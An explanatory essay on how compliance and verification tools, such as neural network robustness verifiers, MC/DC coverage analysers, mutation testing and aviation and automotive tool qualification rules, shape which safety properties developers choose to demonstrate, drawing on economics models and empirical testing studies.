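# How Compliance Tools Influence Which Safety Properties Developers Demonstrate

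## What compliance tools do, and how they could steer developers

Compliance tools are programs that developers use to produce evidence that a system meets a law, a technical standard or a customer's requirement. Some measure how much of a program's code its tests run. Others search source code for forbidden constructions, prove statements about neural networks, or score a chatbot on a fixed set of questions. Regulators and customers seldom have the time or access to examine a system themselves, so much of what they learn about its safety comes from these tools. The tools may also affect what developers check. A team with a tool for one property has a reason to demonstrate that property, and may neglect another that matters more for safety but has no tool.

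A self-driving car, for example, needs a classifier, a program that takes a picture of a road sign and names its type. An engineer might want to know whether the classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly (its local robustness), and whether the pictures it learned from resemble the roads where the car will drive (its data coverage). Verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a neural network, can sometimes answer the first question. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports proofs of local robustness on 53.8% of 250 images for a network that told two German signs apart. Networks that handle all 43 German sign types are much harder to verify. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, posed 45 questions about the local robustness of three such networks.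 In the 2026 round of an annual contest for verifiers, no tool proved robustness in any of the 45, and the most successful one found a slight pixel change that altered the network's answer in 36 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Postovan and Erașcu also tested their networks on Belgian and Chinese signs. The network that did best on German signs classified 96.45% of them correctly, but only 88.17% of the Belgian signs and 81.50% of the Chinese ones, even after the researchers had removed every sign type missing from the German collection. A proof about pixel changes to German pictures could not have revealed that drop. Each question in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and does not include the training pictures.

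### From a rule to an approval

A safety property is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone can test, measure or prove, such as "the program never divides by zero". A specification states the system's intended behaviour precisely enough for a tester or a machine to check it. The files that Postovan and Erașcu wrote for the contest show how much precision a machine needs. For a colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels, the file declares 2,700 numbers, three for each pixel. If one of these numbers is 24 in the original picture and the permitted change is 10, the file limits it to between 14 and 34. The file then describes a failure as a picture within all these limits for which the network scores a wrong sign type at least as high as the right one. A verifier refutes the property by finding such a picture, or proves it by showing that none can exist.

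Several decisions have to be made before anyone can write that file for data coverage. The underlying safety property is that the classifier names signs correctly throughout its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work. Someone has to decide which countries and weather conditions that domain includes, how faded a sign may be, and how many errors are tolerable.

Rules usually start as general demands from a legislature, a standards committee or a customer that a system be robust, fair or adequately tested. The developer translates the demand into specific properties and finds a tool for each. The tool's output, such as a percentage or a list of violations, goes into a file of evidence. An assessor reads the file and decides whether the output fulfils a required step. If it does, the developer earns certification credit. Some industries also require tool qualification,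 in which the developer shows that the tool is trustworthy enough for its output to earn that credit. People exercise judgement at each of these steps, and the available tools can influence any of those judgements.

### Four effects and an innocent explanation

The worry that tools steer developers bundles together four claims, any of which can hold without the others.

A team may choose a property because a tool exists for it. Researchers do this openly. Postovan and Erașcu considered global robustness, a stronger guarantee that covers every picture in a test set at once, but kept to local robustness because the global version makes the problem enormously larger. For another group in the same contest, which wanted to verify networks that help run databases, the tool affected the system as well as the property. Ladner and colleagues record that the original design arranged several networks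 in a tree, which verifiers could not conveniently handle, so the group trained one larger network instead.

Crowding out is a stronger claim. It means that effort spent on one property reduces the effort spent on another. When a team proves local robustness because it can, that proof crowds out other work only if the team would otherwise have spent the time on another property, for example by collecting pictures of Chinese signs.

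People may also take proof of one property as a sign that a system is safe in general. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study of road-sign recognition, warns that formal proofs mostly cover pixel changes and can create a "false sense of security". This is a warning from specialists, not an observed case of someone being misled.

The last claim is that if the writers of the rule ask only for what existing tools can deliver, they have already chosen between properties for the developers who comply in good faith. The verification contest does this harmlessly when it admits a set of questions to the main track if at least half of the competing tool teams vote for it, but a safety standard written that way would deserve more suspicion.

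There is also an innocent explanation for all of this. Regulators may demand a property for good reasons, and vendors then build tools to check it. Researchers, as in any science, also solve tractable problems first and then move on. There are signs that this is happening. *DeepCert* (2021) describes a method that checks speed-sign classifiers against haze and poor contrast as well as pixel changes. The 2026 contest included 72 questions about a more realistic distortion, the slanting of handwritten digits, and six tools answered all of them. Ladner and colleagues still describe robustness to real-world shifts as less studied than robustness to artificial ones. If the innocent explanation is right, that gap should narrow as methods improve, and developers should adopt the new checks even before a rule rewards them for it.

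### A model of divided effort

Economists have a standard model of crowding out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an agent with several tasks and a principal who can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who may therefore neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Here, the developer is the agent, and the regulator or customer is the principal.

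Let t1 be the days that the developer spends on a measured task and t2 the days spent on an unmeasured one. A day on each brings a reward of a1 or a2. Total effort has a cost C, which climbs more and more steeply. The developer chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

a1·t1 + a2·t2 − C(t1 + t2).

The full model also deducts an amount for the risk that measurement errors add to the agent's pay. That amount is the same however the agent divides the effort, so it does not affect that choice.

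The cost depends only on the total number of days, so the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Moving one day from the unmeasured task to the measured one changes the reward by a1 − a2 but doesn't change the cost. If a1 is larger than a2, the developer gains by moving every day to the measured task.

Suppose T days of work cost a developer T²/4, so one more day costs about T/2. Initially, local robustness and data coverage each bring a reward of 6 a day. The developer works 12 days, has no preference about how to divide them, and will split them evenly if a manager asks. Then a verifier becomes available whose output earns certification credit, and the reward for local robustness rises to 10 a day. The developer now works 20 days, all on local robustness, for a net gain of 100. Splitting the 20 days evenly would have yielded 60. Total effort has risen by two thirds, which looks like progress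 in the evidence file, but work on data coverage has stopped. Raising the daily reward for data coverage from 6 to 9 would not bring it back, because local robustness would still pay more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the whole job is worthless without it, the best contract does not reward the measured task, however well the principal can measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applied this reasoning to the oil company BP. He thought pressure for measurable success in exploration probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since small delays in repairing backup systems appear harmless and are hard to monitor. With compliance tools, unlike at BP, the measured task is also safety work, so a shift toward it does harm only if the neglected property was worth more.

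The all-or-nothing result also depends on assumptions that often fail, including one about motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who like working up to a point, but in the version with perfect substitutes they like work in general, so the rewarded task can absorb all of it. Engineers who care about data coverage in particular behave differently. Suppose that, on top of the outside reward of 6, they initially value further work on coverage at 8 a day, and this private value falls by 1 with each day they put in. They will then spend four days on coverage, at which point the two tasks are equally attractive, and 16 on local robustness, so in this example professional conscience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

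Tasks can also help each other. Suppose the principal measures the first task without error and cannot measure the second, and the agent does some of both. The best reward for the measured task is then

a1 = B1 − B2·(C12/C22),

where B1 and B2 are the values to the principal of a little more work on each task. The fraction compares how much work on the measured task raises the cost of the unmeasured one (C12) with how fast the unmeasured task grows costlier on its own (C22). It comes to the number of unmeasured days that one more measured day displaces. When work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more generously than its own value would suggest. Verification could plausibly work like this. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), which deals with a different kind of classifier, shows a small pixel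 change that turned an "80" speed limit into a "30". A developer who asks why might discover that the training pictures included too few worn "80" signs, and go out to photograph more.

Another difficulty is that approval is often pass or fail, whereas in the model every additional day earns a reward. Suppose a team has 20 days, and a rule requires a fixed piece of evidence that takes 12 days to produce by hand and four with a tool. The tool frees eight days, which the team may spend on data coverage or on its next product, and the model does not predict which.

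### Properties that fit every customer

The reward for demonstrating a property depends partly on who sells the tools to demonstrate it, and some properties have a commercial advantage. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi. Researchers therefore cannot prove that a network does such a task correctly, so they look for narrower properties to prove. He writes that robustness is the most studied of these, partly "because it is generic in nature".

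A vendor can check a generic property with almost no knowledge of the application. To check local robustness, it needs the customer's network, some correctly labelled inputs and a number for the size of the change. The same product can serve a carmaker, a hospital and a bank. Similarly, "the program never divides by zero" means the same thing in a pacemaker and in a lift. Another of Albarghouthi's examples is specific to its application. A network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions should turn the aircraft right if another approaches from the left. Somebody who understands air traffic had to write that requirement, and a hospital has no use for it. A vendor can spread the cost of a generic check over all its customers, but has to pay for new expertise each time it writes specific checks for another application. Even if every buyer cared more about specific properties, the cheaper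 products would tend to check generic ones.

Generic properties still require some judgement. The size of the permitted change should reflect how pictures vary on real roads, but a verifier will run with any value. Postovan and Erașcu used five sizes, from 1 to 15, and derived none of them from a camera or a road. The tools can also handle specific properties once somebody has written them down. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, gave the contest networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of its questions required the estimate to stay within an expected range under stated conditions. Seven tools answered all 62 questions in the set. Specifications for properties like these are scarce, and they do not come with the tool.

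### What would count as evidence

To show that a compliance tool steers developers, a study must estimate what they would have done without it, so a record of what they did is not enough. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence. It would count the hours or tests that teams gave to local robustness and to data coverage before and after a tool began to earn them credit, preferably alongside the same counts for developers not covered by the relevant rule. Without that comparison group, the effects of a new rule could be mistaken for the effects of a tool introduced with it. A controlled experiment that gives the tool to randomly chosen teams isolates the cause best, but it usually lasts only days and uses small tasks. Developers can also explain their reasons, which a count of hours doesn't show, though they are not always candid about those reasons or even aware of them.

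The school tests in Holmström's lecture show how these kinds of evidence can work together. Scores in Atlanta rose and fell by extraordinary amounts within a single year, which raised suspicion but proved little. Investigators then established that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests.

Studying overreading and tool-shaped rules requires other evidence. To test for overreading, a researcher could give assessors the same file with and without a robustness proof and ask them to rate a danger that the proof does not address. To find out whether tools shaped the rules, the researcher could read the drafts and minutes of the committees that wrote them.

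Much of the evidence that is easiest to find is consistent with steering but does not establish it. The large literature on local robustness fits the innocent explanation just as well. The accuracy lost in making the two-sign network provable is also only consistent with steering. Without special training, that network was right 98% of the time, but the researchers could not certify any of the images they tested. The training that made proofs possible lowered its accuracy to 72%. A carmaker that shipped the less accurate version to get the certificate would be a clear case of steering, but the experiment involved no carmaker. Postovan and Erașcu's remarks are better evidence about motive because they explain why they chose the easier property, but they were writing questions for a contest and had no regulator to satisfy.

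## Test coverage in aircraft software

In 1992 the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-178B, a standard for developing and testing airborne software. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies such software only if it complies with this standard or its successor, DO-178C. The strictest rules apply to Level A software, whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. As Dupuy and Leveson (2000) explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, developers must test Level A software against its requirements, then add any tests needed to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure of structural coverage.

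The order of these steps matters. If a requirement says that the flight guidance system must leave a mode after a certain delay, testers write down the inputs and the expected result without consulting the code. They then run these tests while a coverage tool records which parts of the code they exercise. An unexercised part can mean that the testers overlooked a case, that the programmers added a feature nobody had specified, or that the code is dead and no input can reach it. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the same sequence under the newer standard, with developers adding tests from the requirements where coverage is incomplete.

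Coverage therefore measures how much of the code the tests exercised, not whether the requirements describe the right behaviour. Dupuy and Leveson point out that MC/DC has no direct connection to a system's safety requirements, although its purpose is to make software safe. An assessor can read a coverage figure off a report but must understand the aircraft to judge the requirements. According to Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing*, updated aviation guidance lets developers replace some tests with simulation or with formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software.

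### One decision, written two ways

A decision in a program combines true-or-false conditions with operators such as "and" and "or". Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers on landing if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left landing gear (B) or the right one (C) has touched the ground. The decision is A and (B or C). To satisfy MC/DC, the tests must make the decision and every condition come out both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough, each named by the values of A, B and C in that order, with T for true and F for false.

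| Test | Correct outcome | Outcome if the program ignores C |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true |
| FTF | false | false |
| TFF | false | false |
| TFT | true | false |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. In each pair, the outcome changes. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so a tester could try them all, but ten conditions have 1,024. The number of tests needed for MC/DC grows only in proportion to the number of conditions, which is much of its appeal.

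Now suppose a programmer accidentally drops C while revising the code. The spoilers will then stay down if only the right gear has touched the ground. When the testers rerun their four tests, TFT will fail, revealing the mistake.

The programmer could also have written the original code in two steps, t = (B or C) followed by (A and t). The aircraft would behave as before, but MC/DC would now apply to two small decisions separately, and the three tests TFF, TTF and FFT would satisfy it. In the first decision, B alone changes t between TFF and TTF, and C alone changes it between TFF and FFT. In the second, the same tests supply every combination of A and t that MC/DC requires. However, if a later revision drops C, all three tests still pass. C makes a difference to t only in FFT, where A is false and the spoilers stay down whatever t is, an effect engineers call masking.

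Neither version offers much protection if the programmer forgot C. The code would then read "A and B", and a coverage tool would not detect the omission. The tests could reach 100% coverage without trying a landing on the right gear alone. Only a tester working from the requirement would have a reason to try that landing.

Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured how much the way a program is written affects how well MC/DC tests find faults in practice. They took four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, two that manage cockpit displays and two that choose flight guidance modes, and prepared two equivalent versions of each. One version used many simple decisions, and the other combined them into fewer complex ones. A program then generated tests that reached the highest possible MC/DC on each version. To evaluate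 the tests, the researchers made copies of the software, known as mutants, and planted one small fault in each, such as a wrong operator.

For the larger display system, the simple version needed a median of 27 tests and the complex version 450. When testers checked only the system's outputs, the 27 tests detected 1.5% of the faults and the 450 tests detected 67.8%. The gap was much smaller for the other display system, where 69 tests found 85.0% and 250 tests found 88.8%. Some of the improvement must come from running more tests, since the study did not use the same number of tests for both versions. When testers could also inspect every internal variable, the simple versions did slightly better because they have more variables to inspect. However, specifying the correct value of each variable is impractical for most testers.

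The researchers also ran the tests for the simple versions on the complex ones. Coverage fell from 100% of what was achievable to between 13% and 68%, so the same tests of the same behaviour can look complete or badly inadequate depending on how the code is written. Tests for the complex versions lost almost no coverage when run on the simple ones.

Gay and colleagues conclude that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat" by splitting up decisions. They did not study whether any manufacturer has done so, and programmers have legitimate reasons to split decisions, including clarity and speed. Developers may also get the same effect without choosing it. When the study appeared, Simulink, a program in which engineers design control software as diagrams, measured MC/DC separately for each logical operator, which is equivalent to measuring it on the simple version. The researchers recommend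 measuring coverage on the complex version, regardless of which version runs on the aircraft, and built tools that convert one into the other.

The coverage figure can also vary with the measuring tool. Vilkomir, Alluri and colleagues (2017) unexpectedly found significant differences in how tools measured partial MC/DC. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used such disagreements to find bugs in C coverage tools, by running randomly generated programs through several tools and investigating any conflicting reports. Disagreement over partial coverage probably matters less to a Level A developer, who must close or explain every gap, than to a customer who accepts 90%. Aviation also has a process for qualifying tools.

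### Letting a machine write the tests

DO-178B uses coverage to check tests that people derived from requirements, but a developer can also create tests just to achieve coverage. A program called a model checker makes this easy. The developer uses it to try to prove, for example, that a certain condition can never affect the decision it belongs to. If the claim is false, the model checker produces a sequence of inputs that refutes it, and that sequence becomes a test. Repeating this for every condition yields full coverage with little human effort.

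Heimdahl, George and Weber gave an early warning about this practice in 2004, in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*. They took a nearly production-ready model of a flight guidance system and made 100 copies, each with one planted fault. They used a model checker to generate tests for three coverage measures, all simpler than MC/DC. For comparison, they spent the same amount of time generating and running random tests.

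Random testing revealed 66 of the faults. The tests that a model checker generated to cover every state of the model revealed 32, those for every transition between states 58, and those for every decision 56. The generated tests averaged little more than one step, and many used a shortcut. An aircraft has two flight guidance systems, one active and one on standby, and the active one can command the other into any mode. The model checker put the system under test on standby and had it commanded into each mode, so the tests barely exercised the complicated rules for choosing modes. When the researchers blocked the shortcut, the tests for state coverage found 46 faults and those for transition coverage 59, still fewer than random testing found.

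In 2015, *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, reported a larger experiment that added MC/DC and systems outside flight guidance. It used the four Rockwell Collins systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a pump that delivers drugs to patients. The researchers created 250 mutants of each system and removed those they could identify as behaving identically to the original. They also removed redundant tests from each generated set, then compared the set with random tests of the same total length.

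They also tried a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, which deals with masking by requiring a test to show that a condition affects its decision and that the effect reaches something the tester checks. In the spoiler example, a test in which C changes t would count only if t also changed the final command. The table gives the median percentage of planted faults that each kind of test detected when testers checked only the outputs.

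| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length | Tests generated for Observable MC/DC | Random tests of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
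| Drug pump, prescriptions | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
| Drug pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

Random tests outperformed automatically generated MC/DC tests on all four avionics systems but were nearly useless on the other three systems. Large parts of those three become active only after a particular sequence of events, which a model checker can work out but random inputs seldom produce. The results therefore don't justify replacing coverage with random testing, but they do show that tests can reach nearly 100% coverage and still find less than a fifth of the planted faults.

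Observable MC/DC outperformed random testing in every case compared. Part of its advantage over ordinary MC/DC came from longer test suites. On the first display system, random tests also improved, from 36.0% to 83.5%, when they were as long as the Observable MC/DC tests. Observable MC/DC is stricter than ordinary MC/DC, so it also takes more resources and is harder to satisfy. On the docking and pump systems, the test generator could meet only 51% to 76% of the criterion's requirements.

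Gay and colleagues compared tests generated to achieve MC/DC with subsets selected from a pool of 1,000 random tests to preserve the pool's coverage. On the vertical flight guidance system, both methods achieved more than 99% MC/DC, and their random counterparts were similarly effective. However, the generated tests found 59.3% of the faults, while the selected tests found 81.9%. Selecting tests by coverage also found more faults than selecting them at random on all four avionics systems, but only by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points, and the smallest difference could be due to chance. Coverage was therefore mildly useful for choosing among varied tests, but a poor sole target for automatic test generation.

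The explanation is that MC/DC requires little of a test. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Gay, Staats and colleagues observe that generated tests tend to take the shortest route to the code in question, leave most inputs at their default values, and stop before an error can reach an output. A person writing a test from a requirement has to think about a whole manoeuvre and its result, so the test exercises much that the criterion does not require. Engineers devised these criteria when they had to write tests by hand, and coverage became a less meaningful measure once tools made the criteria easy to satisfy.

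These findings do not show that certified aircraft carry badly tested software. A developer who follows the intended process does not start from generated tests, and neither experiment included tests that engineers had written from requirements. Gay and colleagues consider it inevitable that some practitioners will generate tests to save money, but they do not report how many do. They also note that following the recommended order depends on the tester's honesty.

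### Faults that are not in the code

The drug pump's developers had kept an early version, which supplied real faults in addition to the planted ones. The part that manages prescriptions had seven real faults and the alarm system had three. After a patient requests an extra dose, the pump should block further requests for a while. Because of one fault, the pump never entered this lockout if the infusion stopped during the extra dose, so the patient could request another as soon as the infusion restarted. Two other faults arose because the developers had not handled the case where a request to start an infusion arrived together with a request to cancel or pause it.

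Most of these were faults of omission, in which the developers had forgotten a feature or the specification had left the correct behaviour unclear. A coverage tool cannot report on missing code, such as the forgotten C in the spoiler example. In the prescription system, a median of 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. A failed test is useful here because it alerts the tester to a fault, but the percentages do not show how many of the seven faults each method exposed.

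The stricter criterion did not solve the problem. On the alarm system, 40.4% of the tests generated for Observable MC/DC failed, compared with 94.4% of the random tests. One fault may account for most of this difference. It made the system miss any alarm condition that occurred in the first step. Random inputs tend to be extreme and create an alarm condition immediately, so nearly every random test triggered the fault. Generated tests often began with less extreme inputs.

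Missing requirements matter more than weak tests for the question of how compliance tools steer developers. A developer can fix weak tests by adopting a better criterion or generator. Finding missing requirements takes other work, such as asking clinicians or pilots what might go wrong, and a team earns no structural coverage credit for it.

### Coverage in real projects

Dupuy and Leveson wrote that aviation companies complained about the cost of MC/DC but were unwilling to publish details of their testing. They therefore studied HETE-2, a satellite that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building for NASA. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction, and a failure could have ended the mission. Following the order intended in DO-178B, the testers tested each mode against its requirements, measured coverage, and wrote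 more tests to fill the gaps.

Most of the gaps were in code that handles errors, such as a broken sensor or an impossible voltage reading. Most of the new tests showed that this code worked, but some found bugs. In one, the software crashed when it selected an incorrect magnetometer value. In another, if a single sun sensor failed permanently, the software kept discarding the data from all the sun sensors.

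The coverage analysis also revealed an error in how the software handled the state of the satellite's solar paddles. The software had originally recorded their state as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own binary digit, so "all deployed" became 15 in decimal, but parts of the code still checked for 1. The software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia once the paddles were deployed. The effect was too small to notice in the simulations, and the error was found only because the coverage analysis showed that one branch of the code never ran.

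Dupuy and Leveson found that every additional test related to an important feature of the software, which counters the criticism that MC/DC makes engineers toggle variables to no purpose. Their evidence for choosing MC/DC over less demanding measures is weaker. Only one problem required MC/DC to detect, and it turned out to be harmless. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle mistake, although they attribute this to luck in how the programmers had written the decision. Only 11% of the decisions contained more than one condition, so the two measures were usually equivalent.

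Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. Nobody spent the same time on more tests from the requirements, or on reviewing the requirements themselves, so the study does not show whether coverage work displaced something better. The coverage work did uncover features that the specification had left out, which is some evidence that it did not simply distract this team from the requirements.

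Critics of DO-178B cite the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts ran static analysis, which looks for faults without running the program, on its software and reportedly found safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A. Andy German described the project in the defence software magazine CrossTalk (2003). He also compared Level A software with Level B, the next class down, for which the standard does not require MC/DC, to judge whether MC/DC made a difference.

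Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams at the inspection company Lloyd's Register, disputes that reading. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion among safety engineers, Daniels (2019) recounts that time pressure forced his team to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. Most of the software had not been through the full DO-178B process. One C program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines and a design that did not match its requirements, but it had not yet been tested. This objection removes most of the case's value as evidence, but perhaps not all, because a second company analysed about half the software, and another account places that company's work after certification. The best result, four anomalies per thousand lines, came from the mission computer. Its programmers had used SPARK, a restricted programming language designed for static analysis, so the contrast is better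 evidence about SPARK than about coverage.

### SQLite and the cost of defensive code

SQLite is a small database engine that runs in most phones and web browsers. Its creator, Richard Hipp, adopted MC/DC though no regulator required it. He told Bell in *The Untold Story of SQLite* that he used to boast that the program had no serious bugs, until Google put it into Android phones and crashes came in constantly. He was working for Rockwell Collins at about that time, and the company introduced him to DO-178B. He decided to write enough tests to reach 100% MC/DC. Getting to 90% or 95% was fairly easy, but the rest took a year of 60-hour weeks. He says the bug reports from Android then stopped, and the team "didn't really have any bugs for the next eight or nine years".

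This is one man's recollection, without a comparison group. Spending a year closely examining every branch of a program might improve it whatever the target. Hipp himself has given a counterexample, quoted in Willison (2025). He says the developers of PostgreSQL, a larger database engine, do without this level of testing and still have few bugs because they have an elaborate peer review process and tend to leave old code alone.

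Software can also have bugs that nobody has reported. In 2014 a practical new tool appeared for fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with malformed inputs to see whether it fails. For a while fuzzers found many problems in SQLite, despite its full coverage. SQLite's developers explain why in their account of its testing. Careful programmers write defensive code, which checks for situations they believe can never arise. If they are right, no test can make such a check come out both ways, so it counts as a gap in coverage, and deleting it raises the coverage figure. But the programmers may be wrong, and then the check may be all that prevents an attacker from crashing the program. The developers conclude that MC/DC works well for making software reliable in normal use but discourages code that protects against attack.

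On HETE-2, the same measure had drawn attention to error handling. Testers could simulate a broken sensor, so the need for coverage led them to test the software's response. When nobody can construct an input that triggers an error, coverage instead gives programmers a reason to remove the code that handles it.

SQLite's developers kept their defensive checks and marked them for exclusion from the coverage figure. Other teams could do the same if their customers or assessors accept the exclusions. Since 2014, SQLite's developers have also shifted most of their test computing time to fuzzing, and one of their fuzzers now tries about 500 million cases a day. They still maintain 100% MC/DC, and say that it lets them quickly fix the problems that fuzzing finds, with little risk of creating new ones.

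This history is unusually good evidence that tools steer developers, because the developers describe their own priorities. For years they concentrated on the property that MC/DC measures. By their own account, they became concerned about malicious inputs only when a tool arrived that could test resistance to them. Certification credit had little to do with either change. Hipp did hope to sell his MC/DC tests to avionics manufacturers, but he never sold a copy.

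### Mutation testing at Google

Google provides evidence from far more developers. Its engineers built a tool that plants small faults in a program, as the coverage researchers did, but shows them to the developers writing the code. If a faulty version, called a mutant, passes all the existing tests, the developer learns of a specific mistake those tests would miss and can write a test to catch it.

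Petrović and colleagues examined what developers did with this information in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). Developers on projects with longer exposure to the tool tended to write more tests. Their tests also improved, in that the more mutants developers acted on, the fewer survived in their later changes. The new tests detected mutants other than those that had prompted them, even though developers could have satisfied the tool with narrow tests that served no other purpose, as the model checker did with MC/DC.

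The researchers also examined past faults and asked whether the tool would have produced a mutant related to each one. They found strong evidence of such links, and judged it likely that showing developers these mutants could have prevented faults. This part of the study reconstructs what might have happened. The link between exposure and testing is an observed association, so teams that stayed with the tool may have differed in other ways. Larger and better test suites are also not a measure of what work developers set aside to write them. With those reservations, the study is direct evidence that a testing tool changes what developers test, in this case for the better.

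The benefit depended on years of work to filter out mutants that weren't worth testing. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that developers initially judged only 15% of the mutants productive. Tests for the rest would have made the test suite harder to maintain without making it more effective. Over six years, Google's engineers used developers' feedback to suppress categories of useless mutants. They also limited the tool to one mutant per line, and only on lines that a developer had just changed and that tests already covered. The productive share rose to 89%. Developers of Level A software have much less freedom to skip unhelpful tests, because every condition counts toward MC/DC even if an engineer expects to learn nothing from testing it.

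## How aviation and car makers decide which tools count

An aircraft developer who wants certification credit for a tool's output may first have to qualify the tool, because its mistakes can end up in the certification evidence. If a coverage analyser reports 100% when the tests reached only 90% of the code, the testers stop too early and leave the other 10% untested. By contrast, Google's engineers could adopt their mutation tool as soon as they found it useful.

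Cofer, an engineer at Rockwell Collins, explained in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (2015) that developers must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step required for certification, unless they verify its output by other means. A qualified tool must give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. Developers do not have to qualify a tool if they claim no certification credit for it.

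### From two kinds of tool to five levels

DO-178B distinguished development tools, such as code generators, which produce part of the airborne software and can insert errors into it, from verification tools, such as coverage analysers, which can only miss errors. In 2011 DO-178C replaced these categories with three criteria and five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and a companion document, DO-330, set out what developers must do at each level. Pothon (2013) writes in the guide *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee thought tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis and wanted to encourage their use. It kept DO-330 separate so that other industries could adopt it and a vendor could follow one qualification process for several markets.

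A tool meets criterion 1 if its output becomes part of the airborne software. It meets criterion 3 if it automates a check and the developer claims credit only for that check. Criterion 2 applies when the developer also uses the result to justify skipping another step.

The same proof tool can therefore fall under criterion 2 in one project and criterion 3 in another. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, gives the example of a team that proves its code conforms to its detailed requirements and then drops its unit tests, which exercise each small piece of code separately. Dropping the tests brings the tool under criterion 2. Pothon explains that this calls for extra caution because DO-178C relies on overlapping checks, so that one may catch what another misses, and the team has removed one.

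| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: output flies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: check replaces other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: check stands alone | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level and TQL-5 the least. Lawford counts 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 24 more at TQL-4. At TQL-5, the company that uses the tool writes down what the tool must do in its project, installs it, and runs tests to show that it does this. From TQL-4 to TQL-1, assessors also want evidence of how the makers built the tool, including requirements that describe every function, and proof that somebody verified the tool against those requirements. Cofer compares the burden at these four levels with that of the safety-critical software itself.

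### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts from the process around the tool. The developer first decides the tool impact (TI). It is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The developer then judges how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the malfunction, which is the tool error detection (TD) class. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less. Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as Validas, a German tool qualification company, sets out in *What Is Tool Classification?*

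| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the qualification methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be. At TCL3 and the two highest danger grades, the standard gives most weight to testing the tool and building it under a safety standard, as Bagnara (2021) explains in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*. It gives less weight to a record of past use, which a new tool cannot have.

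### One analyser and one generator

In aviation, a coverage analyser meets criterion 3, so it needs only TQL-5 even for Level A software. The vendor LDRA classes its own test tools this way in its *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*. A developer could qualify the analyser by running it on small programs whose coverage is known, including some with deliberate gaps.

For cars, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues examine the same failure, which they call "Wrong Coverage Reported", in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*. Testers who believe a false report may leave a fault in code they never ran, so the impact is TI2. If no later step would expose the mistake, the analyser falls into TD3 and TCL3, the most demanding level. But if the team aims for full MC/DC in two separate rounds of testing and measures each with a different analyser, a gap missing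 from one report will probably show up in the other. The team can then argue for TD1, which brings the analyser down to TCL1 and removes the need to qualify it. Slotosch and colleagues warn that the argument holds only if both rounds have equally strict goals and comparable test design, and that tools which share a component can fail in the same way.

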